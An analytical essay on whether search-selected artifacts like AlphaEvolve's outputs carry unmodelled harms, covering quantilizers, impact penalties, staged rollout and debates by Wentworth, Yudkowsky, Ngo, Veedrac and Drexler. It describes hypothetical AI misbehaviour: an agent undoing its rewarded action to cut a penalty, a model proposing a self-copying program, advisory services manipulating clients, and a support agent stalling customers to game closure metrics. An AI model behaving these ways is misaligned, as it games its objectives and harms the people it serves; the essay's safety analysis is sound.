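Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that costs 1,000 units, so the average harm is 0.1 units. Suppose also that the flaw always produces a top score. The other candidates' scores are normally distributed, and the table gives the average score of those candidates in standard deviations:

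| Choice | Average ordinary score | Chance of the flaw | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any candidate at random | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% | 1 |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.67 | 1% | 10 |
| The best of 10,000 candidates | 3.85 | 63% | 632 |

Choosing from the top 1% instead of taking the best of 10,000 lowers the score by about a third and the expected harm by a factor of more than 60. That may be worthwhile for a database but not for a kernel that engineers can test thoroughly.

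Quantilizers help less with a common side effect that rises gradually with the score. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, choosing from the top 1% lowers the average side effect from 1.16 standard deviations above normal to 0.80. The side effect shrinks by the same proportion as the score, so a quantilizer has little advantage here over running a smaller search.

The bound also gives no useful protection if ordinary candidates from the base distribution are already harmful. For AlphaEvolve, it is unclear what the base distribution would be, since each candidate builds on earlier high scorers. By the end of a run, the database contains the results of many rounds of selection, and choosing at random from its top 1% wouldn't undo that selection. To get the guarantee, a user would have to draw candidates independently from a fixed source and give up much of what makes the search effective.

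### Penalising change

An impact measure subtracts a penalty from an artifact's score for changing the world, so nobody has to decide in advance which changes are bad. Suppose scheduling rule P recovers 0.7% of capacity and changes network traffic by 5%, while rule Q recovers 0.6% and changes it by 1%. With a penalty of 0.05 points for each percentage point of change, P scores 0.45 and Q scores 0.55, so the search selects Q. The penalty is the same for increases and decreases, so a rule that usefully reduced traffic by 5% would lose as many points as P.

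Listing every quantity that should stay the same is difficult. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli propose a more general measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give an agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. For instance, breaking a vase makes it impossible to achieve any goal that needs the vase. In small simulated worlds, the method prevented side effects even when the researchers generated the extra goals at random.

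A penalty has to be strong enough to change the agent's behavior, but not so strong that doing nothing becomes the best choice. It can also lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, depending on what the penalty compares the world with. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent can collect the reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

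The main limitation of an impact measure for a search-selected artifact is that it can only penalise changes the evaluator calculates. A packing simulator without a network, for example, can't penalise extra traffic. An impact measure can therefore protect things that the evaluator represents but nobody thought to score, such as when the bakery's customers get their bread, but it can't prevent the queue of cars, which the simulation doesn't include.

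### Releasing gradually

Gradual release limits how many machines or people are exposed to effects that the evaluator doesn't model. A company might run a new rule on 1% of its machines, then on 10%, then on half, then on all of them. Before each expansion, it compares these machines with those still running the old rule, and it returns to the old rule (a rollback) if something goes wrong. Gradual release also delays the full benefit, since a rule running on 1% of the machines provides only about 1% of it.

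A small trial can also miss a serious fault. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 machines run a new rule for a week without a failure. That is 700 machine-days, and with a failure rate of 0.43% per machine-day, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. At that rate, the full fleet would average 43 failures a day.

The company also has to monitor more than the quantity that the search optimised, but tracking many measurements produces false alarms. If it tracks 100 unrelated measurements and investigates every difference large enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time, a harmless rule will trigger about five investigations. The comparison can also fail when the two groups share a resource. If the new rule overloads a network link that all the machines use, the machines running the old rule slow down too, so the difference between the groups understates the harm.

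Rolling back a release restores the old code but may not undo the release's effects. The bakery can return to its previous rule after a month, but the farms have already cancelled their orders. A company that has filled its recovered capacity with new jobs may not have room for them under the old rule. An overloaded system may stay overloaded after a rollback if clients keep resending their requests. Engineers can reduce these problems by leaving some of the recovered capacity unused for a while and by backing up any data the new rule can delete, though both use resources the rule was meant to save.

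The effects of released hardware are the hardest to limit. A company can install new chips gradually, but by then it has usually paid for the design and the first production run. Designers can add a switch that turns off a faulty circuit, but this works only if the rest of the chip can do without that circuit.

Kon and colleagues' prefetcher shows how a design can make it hard to switch back to the standard component. They suggest using it to halve the processor's largest cache, which could free enough space for about 20% more cores. In simulation, a processor with their prefetcher and half the cache was 0.88% faster than one with the standard prefetcher and the full cache. If the maker found a fault in the new prefetcher and switched back to the standard one, the missing cache would leave the processor 8.6% slower.

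## Do unmodelled effects bring back the danger of unbounded optimisation?

Interfaces, proofs and gradual release all leave some effects uncovered, and critics of bounded search can build a case on those effects. Laid out in full, the case has five premises:

1. A search selects strongly for a score.
2. The score omits some of the artifact's consequences.
3. Deployment makes the omitted consequences real.
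4. Selection pushes them towards harmful extremes.
5. Nothing caps them.

If all five hold, a bounded evaluator only delays the danger, even if no machine involved has goals. The search stays inside its bounds, but the deployed artifact has the open-ended effects that people hoped to avoid by keeping the search away from the world.

### Why the first three premises are not enough

The first three premises are true of most artifacts in use. A search like Klarna's, with thousands of candidates, selects strongly. Outside pure mathematics, almost every score omits some effects. Deployment makes those effects real more or less by definition, though other software sometimes cancels them out.

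But these three premises establish only that an artifact will have effects nobody scored, not that those effects will be dangerous. Suppose a publisher searches through 10,000 rules for breaking paragraphs into lines, scores them on how evenly they space the words, and uses the winner in all its books. The rule makes some books a page longer and others a page shorter, which the evaluator never scored. All three premises hold, but the effect is only a slight change in how much paper the publisher uses.

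The fourth premise holds only in searches where the omitted harm rises with the score and eventually outgrows the benefit. Google has published nothing that shows whether its scheduling rule came from such a search. Even if it did, a cap can stop the harm, as the forced merge did in the database example.

Dropping the fourth premise and keeping the fifth gives a different argument. An artifact may happen to have a terrible effect that selection did nothing to encourage, and there may be nothing to limit that effect. The result could be just as disastrous, but a weaker search wouldn't make the design safer, because someone who found it by luck would face the same risk. Taking more care about releasing powerful things would help.

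### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model, GPT-N, for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as promised, he shares the plans online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. Nobody asked GPT-N about this risk, although it would have answered correctly.

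Wentworth draws two main lessons. The first is that people can't take information back once it is public, so an AI restricted to reversible actions couldn't tell anyone anything. The second is that a tool is safe only if its user knows how to use it safely. A table saw's dangers are obvious, so its user can work out how to avoid them. But a very capable AI is valuable mainly for problems too complicated for people, where the user probably won't know which questions to ask.

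The scenario works just as well if a search, rather than a prompted GPT-N, produces the generator design. Suppose the evaluator simulates each generator and scores it on power, cost and ease of assembly. The score has no term for weapons, so the bomb is an unmodelled effect. Selection may well push this effect towards an extreme, since making the generator cheaper and easier to build also lets more people make the bomb.

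The engineering determines whether anything limits the harm. One commenter on the post mentions a truck driver who worked out the design of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, and asks why such devices aren't going off everywhere. Another replies that the driver seems to have had no enriched uranium, so he had not built a weapon. Scarce materials limit what anyone can do with bomb plans. Wentworth's scenario removes that limit by assumption, but it would apply to a real generator that needed a rare fuel.

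Another critic objects that nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife. This critic says the usual case for tool-like AI is that a tool doesn't optimise against people, which avoids one class of risk. The critic wants anyone worried about the remaining risks to show that they are likely enough and bad enough to matter. This is a fair demand, and the scenario doesn't meet it. It shows that a design can work perfectly and still be catastrophic, but not how many designs are like that.

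Some readers classify the case as misuse and would restrict access to the model. In reply to a similar suggestion, Wentworth agrees that this is necessary but doesn't think it is enough. A small group of trusted, well-meaning users could publish the generator without thinking of the bomb.

### Is the danger in the plan?

In a written debate in September 2021, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked whether a very capable planner would be safer if it only wrote its plans down for people to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, replied that this wouldn't remove the danger. If an AI designs tiny machines and encodes them as DNA, it hardly matters whether the AI sends the code to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

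Yudkowsky also described a mindless device, a sort of broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. Some of those outputs might kill its programmers. The device wouldn't need to dislike them, because certain deaths would lead to more paperclips.

On this view, the danger depends on how much work it takes to find the plan. A program that prints "go save the world" is harmless because it has done no work. A plan that would actually save the world must get many complicated facts right, and a search powerful enough to find it could do terrible damage if its target were slightly wrong.

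Ngo then proposed a planner that considers only imaginary situations. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system could exist and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he pointed out that somebody could give it the real situation without changing its internals. Nate Soares, who was moderating, noted that readers might still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real, but said that a single extra command would remove it.

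This is a good reason not to rely on merely having a person between the search and the world. But a hard search doesn't always produce a dangerous output. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices took a great deal of search to find, but its only use is multiplying matrices. Yudkowsky made a similar exception for mathematics. He said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once, because a system that only proved theorems seemed much easier to build safely. The danger therefore depends on how much of the world an answer has to work through, as well as on how hard it is to find.

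Yudkowsky's worry also differs from the worry about unmodelled effects. In his examples, the planner's model includes people, and the planner acts on them because this improves its score. An evaluator that doesn't model people can't favour a candidate for manipulating them. Making an evaluator more complete can therefore create a new problem. If the bakery's simulator had predicted which customers would cancel but still scored only minutes per stop, then even before the van left the yard, the search could have found the rule that drives away the farms. To prevent this, the bakery would have to include lost customers in the score as well as in the simulation.

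The two researchers didn't settle how far narrow systems can go before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a car that drives well only if it is painted red. Such a car is possible in principle, but the first one developers find that drives well in red will probably drive well in blue too. Shah (2022), summarising the debate for a newsletter, also presents this as a claim about the simplest way to get world-changing plans, not the only way. The comparison fits the general language model that writes AlphaEvolve's edits much better than it fits the packing formula, which can only score machines.

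*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a write-up from later that month, starts from the observation that AI has solved several grand challenges, such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. AlphaEvolve's results partly fit both views. The scheduling rule is extremely narrow, but the search that found it relied on a general model's ability to write code.

### When a good answer is a dangerous one

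*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, by Veedrac, tells a story about a language model with no wants, no memory and no ability to plan for longer than about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and the model answers with a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and then runs all the code.

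The owner reads the program and sensibly decides not to run it, but Veedrac imagines what would have happened if it had run. It might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or some of the code might have improved the program that called it, kept records, copied itself to other machines and grown into a powerful agent devoted to paperclips. The model would have suggested the program only because it was a good answer to the question.

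Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which brings dangerous things within reach, and that an agent merely acts on what is already within reach. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling another model. If it is only allowed to advise on a factory, it may help invent self-copying machines that somebody can turn into a weapon. If it is only allowed to improve existing technology, it may make computers so much better that someone else builds a dangerous AI.

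The last example is closest to what searches do now. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel made Gemini cheaper to train, though the effect was tiny and Google intended it.

A commenter on Veedrac's post objects that it presents an intuition as an argument, and calls the idea that agency is independent of optimisation power clearly false. The story does depend on a very open-ended question. "A better way to get paperclips" allows any method, including starting a new AI, whereas a search for a packing formula can return only packing formulas. Veedrac also concedes that it is easier to abstain from running the program when no agent is involved. The owner could read the program and ignore it, which would be much harder if an agent were trying to get it run.

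### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler's technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that optimising a system hard for one task usually makes it worse at others. A race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. A search that penalises resource use will remove abilities that don't help with the task, because they take up resources.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to effects. If an objective is limited in space, time and scope, remote effects add nothing to the score, so the search does not favour them. If the score also penalises unintended effects on people, stronger optimisation will reduce those effects. Designing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so AI can do it too without any component having a goal for the world as a whole.

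The report describes a design service that works much like AlphaEvolve. One component interacts with the customer, another turns their wishes into technical requirements, and the core generates, simulates and scores candidates. People compare the results and decide what to build. Drexler also wants the service to report risks and possible misuses, and somebody to monitor designs after release.

A service might learn to push people into accepting its proposals. To prevent this, Drexler proposes scoring advice on what would happen if the client followed it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a client who follows it, but an honest description persuades only half of clients. Plan B is worth 8 and sounds so appealing that 90% follow it. A service scored on actual results would recommend B, which averages 7.2 against A's 5. A service scored on results given acceptance would recommend A, and making A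 sound better would not raise its score.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator for Google's data centres simulated each rule as if Borg were using it, so whether Google's engineers liked a rule couldn't affect its score. A score fitted to an expert's preferences, which Google Cloud also allows, lacks this protection because it rewards whatever the expert tends to like.

Drexler warns that even "effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because people can get what they think they want and still suffer for it. Companies competing for customers may also prefer services that manipulate those customers. Elsewhere, Drexler argues that human supervision need not slow basic AI research, but he explicitly excludes applications that affect the world from that discussion.

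### A harmless search can return a harmful design

Drexler's reasoning supports both the claim that a search over a bounded task gains nothing by influencing the rest of the world and the claim that its output is safe to use. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for the first is only weak evidence for the second.

For example, the fusion generator's evaluator might cover one machine in one simulated garage for one hour. Arming someone would not raise a design's score, and the search wouldn't deceive the engineers or resist if they stopped it, but the design it produced would be just as easy to turn into a bomb.

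Drexler's stronger claim that more optimisation reduces unwanted effects holds only if the score penalises those effects. Like any impact penalty, this can cover only effects that the evaluator represents. Penalising resource use helps in some cases, since a smaller program has less room for unnecessary behaviour, but it can also make unwanted effects more likely. In the fusion case, cutting the number of parts makes the bomb easier to build.

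The first claim is still useful because a search with no reason to interfere would hide a design's faults from inspectors only by accident, whereas a search that gained from their approval might do so deliberately. This makes inspection more reliable, although the inspectors still have to think of the right tests.

### What each side can answer

The obvious remedy in Wentworth's scenario is to ask every time whether the design could be used as a weapon. Drexler's separate services make this easy, because a second service, whose objective doesn't depend on the design's success, can check each finished design for misuse. GPT-N could already have answered the question, so asking it would have prevented the disaster.

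This remedy works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* discusses how to specify a safe fusion reactor. One participant includes radiation levels in the goal, and another asks about toxic chemicals, waste heat, magnets that disrupt nearby electronics, and stray self-copying machines. The first participant suggests giving the AI smaller jobs, such as designing one subsystem from a fixed set of parts, and having people check each one.

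Smaller jobs are easier to check, and they rule out many bizarre solutions. But some dangers appear only in the finished reactor, just as an overloaded computer system can fail even though every component works properly. Somebody would still have to check the whole reactor, and they would face Wentworth's original problem.

The critics' case also has a gap. Wentworth argues that designers should build safety in so that users don't have to think of everything, as with table saws that stop when the blade touches skin. But the designers also have to know which dangers to design for. Wentworth accepts this but argues that asking the right questions once is much better than relying on every user to ask them. That is true of a saw, which thousands of people use in the same way, but less clearly true of a search service that produces a different kind of design for every customer.

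More recent exchanges have mostly been about whether AI systems want anything. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book, accepts that an AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler blames our intuitions about AI on the fact that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution.

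*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's overview of two years of essays, describes AI as "a resource, not a thing", meaning a growing capacity to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale. Drexler could be completely right about this and the fusion generator would be no safer, since no system in that scenario has goals of its own. His picture makes a rebellious machine seem less likely, but it also implies many more new designs, each with effects that somebody has to anticipate.

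### The same premises for three artifacts

How well the argument works depends on the artifact:

| Premise | Borg's packing rule | Garage fusion generator | Agent with broad permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong selection for a score | Yes, among short formulas | Yes, among physical designs | Yes, and the agent then makes choices of its own |
| The score omits consequences | Yes, such as network load | Yes, its use as a weapon | Yes, including most of what it might do in new situations |
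| Deployment makes them real | Partly, since the rest of Borg may correct them | Yes, once somebody builds the weapon | Yes, whenever it acts |
| Selection pushes them towards harmful extremes | Possibly for electricity, unknown for the rest | Probably, since a cheap, simple generator makes a cheap, simple bomb | Probably, if harmful methods help with the task |
| Nothing caps them | False | Nearly true once the plans are public | Depends on the permissions |

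The argument fails at the last step for the packing rule, because Borg limits what the rule can do and Google can replace it. The rule could still cause an expensive outage through some interaction nobody foresaw. But an outage in one company's data centres, however large, would be far less serious than the unbounded consequences in the argument.

The fusion generator satisfies all five premises fairly well, but only because Wentworth chose a design that is powerful, cheap, easy to copy and impossible to recall. Most physical designs lack at least one of these properties. A faulty circuit in Google's next TPU would be hard to remove, but nobody could build a weapon from it in a garage. The argument therefore supports examining designs much more closely than ordinary components if they release a lot of energy or, like organisms, can spread without their makers' help.

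The agent does some of the optimisation after release. *Agents are dangerous* attributes the extra danger to general-purpose search, which lets an agent optimise anything its model of the world covers. Suppose a company searches for the customer-service agent that closes complaints fastest, and tests the candidates on invented customers. After release, the winner reads the company's rules and learns that a complaint closes automatically if the customer doesn't reply within seven days, so it starts asking customers for documents that take two weeks to obtain.

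The candidates may never have done this during the search, because the invented customers had no documents to look for. The company selected an agent that was good at finding ways to close complaints, and the agent found a new one. Here the phrase "brings back optimisation" is literally correct. But the problem doesn't depend on the outer search, since an agent built by hand could do the same thing with the same permissions. The company could prevent it by requiring a person to approve every automatic closure, though that would also remove much of the saving.

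### Don't human designs have the same problem?

People have always released designs with effects they didn't foresee. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers adopted CFCs because the gases didn't catch fire or poison people. In 1974, chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, because the stability that made them attractive also let them survive long enough to reach the upper atmosphere. Most of the argument applies to this case, even though no computer search was involved.

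If every design has unmodelled effects, an objection to search in particular has to be that search makes them larger, more frequent or harder to catch.

Stronger selection can make unmodelled effects larger when the omitted harm grows with the score. A team that designs by hand might compare a dozen options, while a search compares thousands. But human designs also go through strong selection over the years, because companies copy what sells. That process responds to real customers, so unlike an open-loop search, it can favour a product for influencing them.

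Search may also return unfamiliar solutions. An engineer who adapts a known design can draw on decades of experience with its faults, and can usually explain why each part is there. With a circuit that Jeff Dean calls "counterintuitive", engineers have less experience to draw on and are less able to explain the parts. This difference isn't universal. AlphaEvolve's packing formula is short enough to work through by hand, and plenty of human-written software has become too complicated for anyone to explain.

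Human inventors sometimes notice that a design is dangerous and don't publish it. One commenter on Wentworth's post supposes that 99% of the people who invented a fusion generator would see that it could become a bomb and publish nothing. All the published designs would then come from the careless 1%, and a language model trained to imitate published work would imitate them. The 99% figure is hypothetical, but the point also applies to search. A team that receives a design after a weekend of search has far fewer chances to notice a danger than someone who spends years developing one.

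Frequent releases make slow effects harder to trace. If an effect takes six months to become visible and a company releases a new rule every month, the rule responsible will be five or six versions old by the time anyone notices. The company may then blame the current rule, or compare it with the previous one and find no difference.

The number of releases matters as well, and Wentworth and the critic who brought up the knife disagreed about it. Wentworth compared each use of an unsafe tool to rolling dice, so that some rolls are bound to come out badly. The critic suspected that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learn, and hoped that the dangerous rolls would become rare so quickly that their total number would stay limited. The outcome depends on which changes faster. In this invented example, there are 100 releases in the first year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing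 a disaster:

| Releases per year | Chance of disaster per release | Chance of at least one disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 100 | Stays the same | 63% |
| Stay at 100 | Halves every year | 18% |
| Double every year | Halves every year | 63% |

If search is easy to run, the outcome could be the one in the third row, where people learn as fast as the critic hopes but the extra releases cancel out the improvement.

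Omissions are also often easier to find and correct in a search than in human design. The evaluator is a program, so anyone with access can read what it measures. If engineers discover a harm and can simulate it, they can add it to the score and run the search again within days. A search for refrigerants could have included a term for ozone damage soon after the chemists' discovery in 1974. That term would not have removed the CFCs already in the air, some of which take about a century to break down.
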